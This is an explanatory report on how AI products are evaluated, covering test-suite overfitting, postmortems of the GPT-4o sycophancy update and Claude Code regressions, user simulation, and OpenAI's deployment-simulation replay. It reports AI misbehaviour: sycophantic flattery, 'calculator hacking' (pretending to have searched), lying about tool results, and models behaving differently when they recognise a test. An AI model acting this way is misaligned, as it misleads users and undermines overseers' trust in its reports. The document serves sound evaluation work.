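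Outside testers helped fix another fault before that release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would help people evade screening meant to prevent biological misuse. With OpenAI's separate safety filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The retest shows that OpenAI fixed the behavior for those requests. Testing new requests of the same kind would provide stronger evidence, because a team can fix the examples it has seen without fixing the underlying fault.

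### How a suite loses its value

A test suite becomes less informative as a team uses it to make decisions. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 200 tasks, and any two prompts get different results on 10% of the tasks. The highest-scoring prompt will score about 3 points above the true average by luck. If the team chooses that prompt and reports its score, it will announce an improvement that customers never see. This is overfitting, in which a product's test score improves more than its performance elsewhere.

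Automating prompt edits makes it easier to overfit a prompt to its tests. Mullen and Gunderman suggest a loop in which a model edits its own prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests check for new faults. This could save developers a lot of work, but the loop might simply add "if the customer mentions a broken lamp, request approval" to the prompt, which would pass the test without helping a customer with a broken vase.

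Maiorano argues that the marketing assistant's test suite had not become overfitted, because success rates declined as the team added scenarios. That decline suggests the new scenarios were harder, but it doesn't show whether developers had tuned the assistant to the old ones. Maiorano acknowledges that the team would need a fixed set of tests to tell whether the tasks had become harder or the assistant had become worse.

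Suites also become saturated, when the product passes nearly every solvable task. A saturated suite can still detect a loss, but it has little room to show an improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Its tests used short, one-attempt coding tasks and missed the model's gains on longer, more complex work, so the company built a new set of tests for agents. A small rise in a score near 100% can also represent a large improvement, since going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures.

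Finally, tasks become stale when the product or its surroundings change. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 45, a task about a lamp returned after 41 days will have the wrong expected answer. An assistant that follows the new policy will fail, and a developer may mistakenly change it to follow the old one. A suite can also become stale if nobody adds to it. If the shop starts selling furniture, its old tasks won't include a customer who can't carry a broken table to the post office.

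### Keeping a suite useful

The main remedy for overfitting is a held-out set of tasks that developers don't see while they work. The shop could keep 300 of its 1,000 release tasks in a folder that only one tester can open, and give developers only the total score. If a new version gains 5 points on the visible tasks and nothing on the hidden ones, the gain is probably specific to the visible tasks. The tester should run the hidden tasks only before releases, because a developer who can check the score every day can tune the assistant to it without reading a task. If developers need to see a hidden task to fix a serious fault, the tester should move it to the visible set and add a new hidden task in its place.

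Anthropic addresses saturation by keeping two kinds of test suite. A capability suite contains tasks that the product often fails at first, which gives the team something to improve. Tasks that the product already handles go in a regression suite, where the pass rate should stay close to 100%. Once the product reliably passes a capability task, the team moves it to the regression suite and looks for harder ones. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, regularly runs separate suites for measuring quality and detecting regressions.

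The team shouldn't move a task out of the capability suite too soon. An assistant that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing five trials in a row. If the team moves the task after five passes, it will keep causing false alarms in a suite that should rarely fail. Twenty passes in a row would be much better evidence, since the same assistant has only about a 1% chance of achieving that. Moving easy tasks out of the capability suite also lowers its average score, so the team should record the date of each move beside the scores.

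Keeping tasks current requires clear ownership. After trying several arrangements, Anthropic found that it worked best for a dedicated team to maintain the testing software while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run the tests. At the shop, a developer might own the harness and the head of customer support the expected answers. When the return policy changes, the head of support can find every task that depends on the return period, because each task lists the source of its answer.

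### When to start writing evaluations

Anthropic recommends writing evaluations early. It argues that product requirements are easy to turn into test cases at the beginning, while a team that waits too long has to work out what success means from a product already in use. For coding agents, Mullen and Gunderman instead recommend that developers first follow their instincts and use the agent themselves, and run evaluations only once it can do routine work on its own code. They see the main purpose of a suite at that point as making sure that later changes don't make the agent worse.

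Both positions rest on engineering experience, not on a comparison of teams that started early with teams that started late. Anthropic's own examples show that a late start can work. The team behind its coding agent, Claude Code, began by making quick changes based on feedback from employees and users, and added tests later, first for narrow qualities such as conciseness. The team behind Bolt, an app-building tool, began writing evaluations when its agent was already widely used, and built its testing system in three months.

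The better choice depends on who can notice a failure and how much harm it does. People who build a coding agent also use it, so they quickly notice when it writes bad code. The shop's developers don't return broken lamps themselves, so they may never see the customer who gives up after a confusing refusal. The shop may also find it hard to recover a refund from a dishonest customer, while a developer can delete a bad code suggestion.

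This is another reason for the shop to write its refund-limit tests first. For everything else, support staff can start by posing as customers for two weeks while the harness saves every conversation. If they find 30 failures, that will be enough for a first suite, and the shop will have the messages, orders and policy text it needs to recreate each one.

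## What went wrong in releases that had passed their tests?

A release can pass all of its team's checks and still make the product worse for users. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update four days after starting to release it. A year later, Anthropic had to undo or repair three changes to Claude Code, its coding agent. Both companies published accounts of how their tests missed the faults.

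The faults were of different types, and each type needs a different remedy:

| Type of failure | Example at the shop | What the team has to change |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement with no test | The assistant must not promise delivery dates, but no task checks whether it does | Write the test |
| Code that doesn't do what its developers intended | The payment function should add up all refunds on an order, but it starts again from zero when the customer reopens the chat | Fix the code |
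| A suite that is too narrow | The suite measures accuracy on ordinary returns, and a new prompt causes mistakes on engraved gifts | Add tasks of other kinds |
| A correct measurement of a trade-off users don't want | Tests show that a new setting makes replies faster and slightly less accurate; the shop accepts this, but customers would rather wait | Reverse the decision |

These types overlap, because a better test could have caught almost any fault that reaches users. Classifying failures by whether a test was missing would therefore put almost all of them in one type. It is more useful to classify them by which part of the team's work was wrong: the list of qualities it measured, the code, the choice of tasks or the decision.

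### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update to the model combined many small changes to its training, which staff had tested separately. The combined model then went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations covered math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
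- In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked with the model to see whether anything felt wrong.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.
- A/B tests gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the current model.

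During training, OpenAI scores the model's responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those scores. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked beneficial individually had together weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed excessively with users. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential.

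Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or refuted their concern, so it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

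The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also said it would give spot checks more weight, sometimes let volunteers try releases early, and publish known limitations with both small and large updates.

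The sycophancy failure is best classified as a requirement that had no test. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Sycophancy was also measurable at the time, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the spot checks. On that view, OpenAI already had a test in the spot checks but ignored the result.

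The strength of this objection depends on what the testers had found. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the decision to release was as much at fault as the tests. The missing test still matters more, because without it the testers had only their impressions to weigh against several favorable measurements.

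### Why the A/B result was weak evidence

The A/B test may well have measured users' preferences correctly, but those preferences didn't establish that the model served users well, because people can enjoy a response that gives them bad advice. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

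A larger test would not have fixed this. Suppose the shop tries a version of its refund assistant that tells every refused customer that an appeal will probably succeed. In a test with 1,000 customers per version, positive ratings rise from 70% to 78%. The 95% interval for the gain is about 4 to 12 points, so customers do prefer the new version. But if only one appeal in ten succeeds, most customers who appeal will feel misled a week later.

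The test was also not independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval without becoming more useful would do well in both training and testing.

In 2025, after replacing GPT-4o as the default model, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users in a sample of conversations. A new version could endanger all of those users and barely change the average rating in an A/B test.

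### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints in 2026 to three changes:

| Change | Released | Undone or fixed | Result of tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly lower quality and much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returns to an idle session | March 26 | April 10 | No fault found |
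| Limit on the length of replies added to the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | No loss of quality found |

All three were in the settings and code around the model. They affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API that developers use to call Claude models directly. Tests that called the models only through the API would therefore have missed them.

### The reasoning default

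The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons before it acts. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default. It announced the change in its release notes and called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

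Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. The company restored the higher default after more customers said they would rather start with better answers and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

Internal evaluations correctly measured a loss of quality in this case, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that they failed to catch any of the three problems. Anthropic knew about the loss and judged it worth accepting, but users didn't want the trade-off.

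The classification holds only if the loss was slight. Anthropic doesn't give results by type of task, so the loss on difficult tasks may have been large. In *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the complaints, several people who gave Claude small, well-specified tasks had noticed no decline, while the original complaint concerned complex engineering. A few comments are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the suite having too few difficult tasks. If so, this failure belongs with those caused by narrow suites.

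The number of people who kept the medium setting is also hard to interpret. Some may have been content with it, and others may never have connected the worse answers with a setting they could change.

### The caching bug

Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. It also caches the conversation, which makes it cheaper and faster to resend with one new message at the end. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, which makes the next message expensive. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the extreme case of a 900,000-token conversation, where a single message after an hour's break would use a significant share of a user's allowance.

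Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned after more than an hour, and then keep all new reasoning as usual. Because of a bug, the program deleted reasoning again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block. A message sent while Claude was using a tool counted as a new turn, so Claude could lose even the reasoning behind its current work. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which is probably why some users reached their limits sooner than expected.

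The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One was running only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

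The code did not do what its developers intended. They had a precise requirement, to delete the old reasoning once, and a conventional test could check it. The test would leave a session idle for an hour, send three messages and check that exactly one deletion occurred, whatever Claude wrote.

Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. He had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time working in them than in new ones. If many people work this way, the test suite was also too narrow to reflect real use. One user's habits can't show whether they do, but Anthropic could check its usage records. Either way, the code was wrong, and adding tasks to the suite would not have fixed it.

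Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now giving its reviewer access to more code. The experiment is encouraging, but it used a change known to be faulty, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer would raise false alarms on sound code.

### The length limit

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no drop in any of the evaluations it ran, and released it with the model on April 16.

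While investigating the complaints, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 when a particular line was included. Anthropic removed that line in its next release, on April 20.

This is the clearest example of a suite that was too narrow. Coding quality was already a requirement and Anthropic already measured it, but only the broader tests revealed the loss. One low score among many evaluations could be due to chance, and Anthropic does not report the number of tasks or a margin of error. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in two models. Alternatively, the first suite may have had suitable tasks but too few of them, since a 3-point loss can take hundreds of tasks to detect.

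Anthropic says it will now run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also wants more of its staff to use the version the public uses. It promises broader tests and a slower release for any change that might reduce Claude's intelligence.

### Why the complaints were strong evidence

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the reports didn't indicate a single cause.

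The number of complaints could not have shown whether there was a fault, because unhappy people are more likely to post and a popular post encourages others to look for faults. But a complaint with a full transcript can show that a fault exists, even if most users never see it. The symptoms people described, such as forgetfulness and repetition, were also what one would expect from an agent that keeps losing its reasoning. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback through the program or posted reproducible examples allowed it to find and fix the problems.

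Users were also doing the work the product was meant for, often weeks into a project. They returned to old sessions and gave Claude long tasks that the test suite may not have included. For validation, this kind of real use has an advantage over a clean test environment.

The evidence they offered still varied widely in quality. VentureBeat describes a complaint by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, who analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without researching it first, and that its reasoning was much shallower. Cherny disputed her estimate of the reasoning, saying that a recent update had hidden reasoning from users without reducing it. That objection doesn't apply to her finding about edits, which came from Claude's recorded actions. But Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before any of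 the three changes, so those changes can't explain the whole decline.

A more widely shared claim, that Anthropic had weakened Opus 4.6, had much weaker evidence. The operators of BridgeBench, a public benchmark, reported that the model's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof. But the earlier run had 6 tasks and the later one had 30. On the 6 tasks in both runs, the score fell by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance.

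Many users also believed that Anthropic was deliberately reducing quality to save computing power. Anthropic denied this, and the users' evidence didn't establish it. Users could tell that the product had become worse, but they had few ways to find out why.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs from August and September 2025 that its evaluations also missed. One bug sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server at first, and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The evaluations missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still pass a task after a bad step.

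Anthropic responded with evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. Those remedies suit infrastructure bugs, but they would not necessarily reveal that an instruction to be brief was making Claude worse at coding, because in that case the system was working as its developers had configured it.

### Apple's news summaries

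Apple released a feature that condensed news alerts on iPhones. One summary of a BBC alert falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Willison (2024) describes another error, in which the feature shortened a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "Netanyahu arrested".

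The BBC complained in December 2024 about errors in Apple's AI-generated news summaries. In January, Apple promised to make clearer that AI had written the summaries, then suspended them for news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The BBC was a party to the dispute it reported on, but Apple's decision to suspend the feature supports the BBC's account that the errors were serious.

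Apple's public statement doesn't describe its tests, so any classification of the failure is tentative. The tests may have included too few news stories in which changing one word reverses the meaning, or Apple may have known the error rate and considered it acceptable. If a feature gets one headline in 10,000 badly wrong, a test of 1,000 headlines has about a 90% chance of finding no such error, yet the feature will produce about 1,000 of them in every 10 million summaries. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on who is harmed. A false summary of a group chat may confuse one reader, but a false headline appears beside a news organization's logo and can damage its reputation.

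The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders demanded that Apple not bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, which testing can't establish. Apple could instead have employees check each summary before it goes out, or show the publisher's original headline.

### What case reports can't show

Companies choose which failures to explain, and they are more likely to explain the ones users have already noticed. In January 2026, Anthropic introduced a fault in Claude Code's agent harness and removed it two days later. An employee disclosed this in a Hacker News comment. Anthropic published a full report on later, longer failures only after weeks of complaints. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes users who felt the company had initially blamed them.

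Companies' own accounts of these failures can be incomplete even when each statement is accurate. OpenAI said that it had restored a version of GPT-4o with "more balanced" responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding. A test that only compared the April update with its predecessor would therefore have used a faulty baseline.

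Anthropic's report has similar gaps. According to the report, the company reversed the lower effort default on April 7. But Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists that day's change only for business plans and customers who pay for access through an API key or a cloud provider. According to Anthropic's release notes, individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans didn't get the higher default for the older models until version 2.1.117, after the version in which Anthropic says it resolved all three problems (2.1.116).

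The three changes may not have been the only causes. Cherny, posting as bcherny, told one user that the failed sessions had already been running at high effort. Claude had invented facts on turns where it did no reasoning, apparently because of a feature that lets the model decide how long to think. The company's report doesn't list that feature among the causes.

Outside reporting helps fill these gaps but has its own weaknesses. The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks for Opus 4.7, 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Nolan cites these figures as a sign that Claude's code had become worse, but they are nearly the same and don't isolate the effect of Claude Code's settings.

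Warnings can also seem clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI's testers were right that the April model felt off, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out well. An objection from them is a very good reason to delay a release if they object to only one in twenty and most of those fail, but little reason if they object to half of all releases.

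The largest gap in the published cases is that they leave out the failures that tests caught. Suppose one company's gate stops 38 harmful changes in a year and misses 2, while another company has no gate and happens to make only 2 harmful changes. Both companies will have two public failures, although the first company's gate caught 95% of its harmful changes. Published cases therefore can't show how often testing fails, or which type of failure is most common. The shop can collect the missing figures for its own product by recording every fault it finds, when the fault was introduced, and whether a test, an employee or a customer found it first.

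## How can a feature be validated before everyone has it?

The companies' own tests missed the faults in ChatGPT and Claude Code, which users then found during ordinary work. A team can get some of that evidence before releasing a feature to everyone by trying it on a few real customers or on substitutes for them. The table lists seven ways to do this, from the least like real use to the most.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Who bears the risk |
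|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hands-on testing | Poor judgment, odd tone and faults nobody wrote a test for | How often faults occur, and what ordinary customers do | The testers |
| Simulated users | Faults that take several turns to appear | Real confusion, impatience and giving up | Nobody outside the test |
| Replay of past conversations | How often a fault occurs in ordinary messages | Customers' reactions, and uses that are new | Past customers, whose messages the team reuses |
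| Shadow running (the feature runs on live inputs, but nobody sees its output) | Behavior on today's messages and live systems | Customers' reactions | Current customers, but only their privacy |
| Opt-in trial | Real reactions from people who chose to take part | Customers who would never volunteer | Volunteers |
| Small A/B test | The difference a new version makes to a random group of customers | Rare or slow harms | Customers who did not choose it |
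| Gradual rollout | Rarer faults and problems with heavy traffic | Faults that take months to appear | A growing share of all customers |

Later methods give better evidence but put more of the risk on customers. It therefore makes sense to remove as many faults as possible with the early methods, and to expose customers to the feature only when they alone can answer the remaining questions.

### Expert hands-on testing

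Experts can identify why a model's work is weak, which a pass rate doesn't show. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and on a more open-ended research task. The model solved some tasks that were beyond every public model METR had tested, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On the research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize.

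At the shop, five support employees could each pose as a customer in 20 conversations. If a fault occurs in 1% of conversations, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will see it. But 100 conversations are too few to tell whether the true rate is 1% or 3%. The employees also know the refund policy, so they will write clearer requests than most customers do. Adding a few testers who have never read the policy would help. Testers should save any conversation that seems off, because a team can act on an example more easily than on an impression.

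### How well do simulated users stand in for customers?

A second model can simulate the customer, so a harness can run thousands of conversations overnight without human participants. Several studies from 2026 compared these simulated users with real people and found large differences.

The largest of these studies, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, Sierra's customer-service benchmark. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too similar a style and lacked realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. The simulators also rated the service more positively afterwards than people did.

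Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a less consistent error. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse than they were on the hardest ones, so a team can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. An agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer, which is more than many of the improvements a team would hope to detect. The simulators were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a shop that tests with them could overlook the customers it serves worst.

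Most simulated users also can't give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user receives a goal and cannot decline it, so the customer's willingness to continue is built into the setup and not measured. Suppose the refund assistant asks for an order number, then a photograph, then the order number again. A simulated customer will supply all three and get the refund, but a real one may close the window after the second request. The harness would not record that failure.

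Instructing the simulator to be impatient may not fix this. The same paper cites RealUserSim, a project that built simulated users from 7,275 profiles drawn from real conversations. When different models were given identical instructions about how to behave, between 0% and 19.4% of cases showed obvious signs of role-play, depending on the model.

The shop can still use simulated customers to find faults, since an assistant that pays out $140 without approval is faulty whether the customer is real or simulated. It shouldn't use them to estimate how many customers will have their problems resolved. To compare two versions of the assistant, it can run the test with two different models in turn as the customer, and distrust any result that depends on which model plays the customer.

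### Replaying past conversations

Replay avoids the problem of inventing customers by using messages that real ones have already sent. OpenAI has developed a version of this called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
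2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast for the release.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

For example, a customer once told the shop that a lamp had arrived cracked, the old assistant asked for the order number, and the customer gave it. The shop would keep those three messages and have the new assistant write the fourth.

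OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software had removed identifying information from them. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A model judge checked for 20 categories of undesired behavior, such as hateful content, encouragement of delusions, made-up facts and lies about what a tool had returned.

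### How accurate were the forecasts?

A forecast is useful only if it beats simpler ones, so Williams and colleagues compared theirs with two baselines. The first, Challenging Prompts, is a test OpenAI already uses, made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 categories, and the researchers converted its scores into expected rates using its results for earlier models. The second, the previous-rate baseline, assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

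| Comparison | Deployment simulation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times (13 cases, three releases) | 12 right | Challenging Prompts: 7 right |
| Direction of change, all cases that Challenging Prompts covers (27) | 20 right | Challenging Prompts: 16 right |
| More accurate rate for GPT-5.4 (9 categories) | 6 | Challenging Prompts: 3 |
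| More accurate rate for GPT-5.4 (20 categories) | 11 | Previous rate: 9 |
| More accurate rate for GPT-5.4, where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times (11 categories) | 8 | Previous rate: 3 |

The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behavior really occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

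The evidence that simulation beats Challenging Prompts is good for the direction of a change and weaker for exact rates. Three of the six directions that Challenging Prompts got wrong were ties on extremism. None of its extremism prompts drew a bad reply from any of the models, so it couldn't detect a change, which is a real weakness of a small set of hand-picked prompts.

Simulation had no overall advantage over the previous-rate baseline (p = 0.66). It did better in categories where behavior had changed a lot, but the baseline is bound to be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. Still, a team deciding whether to release a model mostly wants warning of large changes, which the baseline can never give because it always predicts no change.

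OpenAI researchers registered a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The table uses the later forecasts. The March forecasts did not beat either baseline by more than chance could explain (p = 0.64 and p = 0.13). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two mistakes in the baselines' figures. Both corrections made their own method look worse, which is a reason to trust the report.

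### Calculator hacking

The automated search for new misbehavior had one success, in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. It found that the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. This was the only significant new form of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations from these deployments, and the search would have revealed it before release. But the researchers ran the search after release, on a single and fairly common fault, and Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of how sensitive the search is.

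The worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have given a much closer forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Any difference in rates had to come from the simulated environment, because the model and the messages were the real ones. They found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. If the environment had matched the live product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

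The shop would have the same problem with its order database. If a customer asked for a refund in October and got one, the database now shows that the shop has paid, so a new assistant given the same request will correctly refuse. Before replaying each message, the shop has to restore the order to its state when the customer sent it.

OpenAI faced a harder version of this problem when it simulated its employees' use of coding agents. It couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the model might do the damage the test was meant to predict, so the researchers used a second model to invent the tools' responses. They gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past responses and read-only access to networks. To check the simulation, they showed a judge one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. Random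 guessing would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. The judge picked it 49.5% of the time when the second model had these resources, up from 11.6% when it didn't.

### What replay misses

OpenAI's method ends after one new reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded to it. If the new refund assistant asks for a photograph in an unfriendly way, the next message on file is still the customer thanking the old assistant. OpenAI says that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments. That is believable for behaviors a grader can recognize in a single reply, such as a made-up fact, but less reassuring for the shop, which needs to know whether customers send the photograph and get their refunds.

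New features have no past conversations to replay. If the shop starts letting customers upload photographs, its old messages will contain none. People may also use a more capable assistant for different things, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Even without a new model, the mix of conversations changes. For a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of that. The researchers suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

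Testing on a sample of messages is likely to miss rare harms. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If the shop replayed 5,000 messages and found no unapproved refunds, the rate would probably be below 0.06%. That could still mean nearly 12 unapproved refunds a month if the assistant writes 20,000 replies, so the shop still needs its refund-limit tasks.

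Finally, someone has to recognize a behavior before anyone can count it. Sycophancy is not one of the 20 categories, though it overlaps with two of them, encouraging delusions and emotional dependence. A replay before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have produced many flattering replies, but they would have affected the decision only if a reader or an automated search had identified flattery as a fault. Some categories also depend on reading the model's reasoning, because a grader can tell that the model knew a statement was false only if the reasoning shows it.

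### Replay with public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so its researchers also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons. This is better than chance, but not reliable enough for an outside auditor to depend on for any single comparison.

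The weakest results concerned agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) identify six categories most closely related to tool use or long tasks, such as lying about tools and claiming unfinished work. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so few of them gave a model a reason to use tools.

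The method did allow a comparison between companies, which can't share their customers' messages. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked a judge whether anything in each reply was misaligned. The resulting ranking put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order as a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The tests might agree because ordinary behavior predicts dangerous behavior, but Sheahan and Carroll think it is also possible that both mostly measure common faults, such as poor judgment about when to refuse.

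A refund assistant uses tools, so WildChat would be a poor substitute for the shop's own records. A shop that has never had an assistant probably has years of emails to its support staff. It can replay the first message of each email conversation and compare the assistant's decision with the employee's.

### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It threatens test validity because a model that behaves better under test will get a score that doesn't reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

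Replayed conversations seem to cause far less suspicion than conventional tests. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
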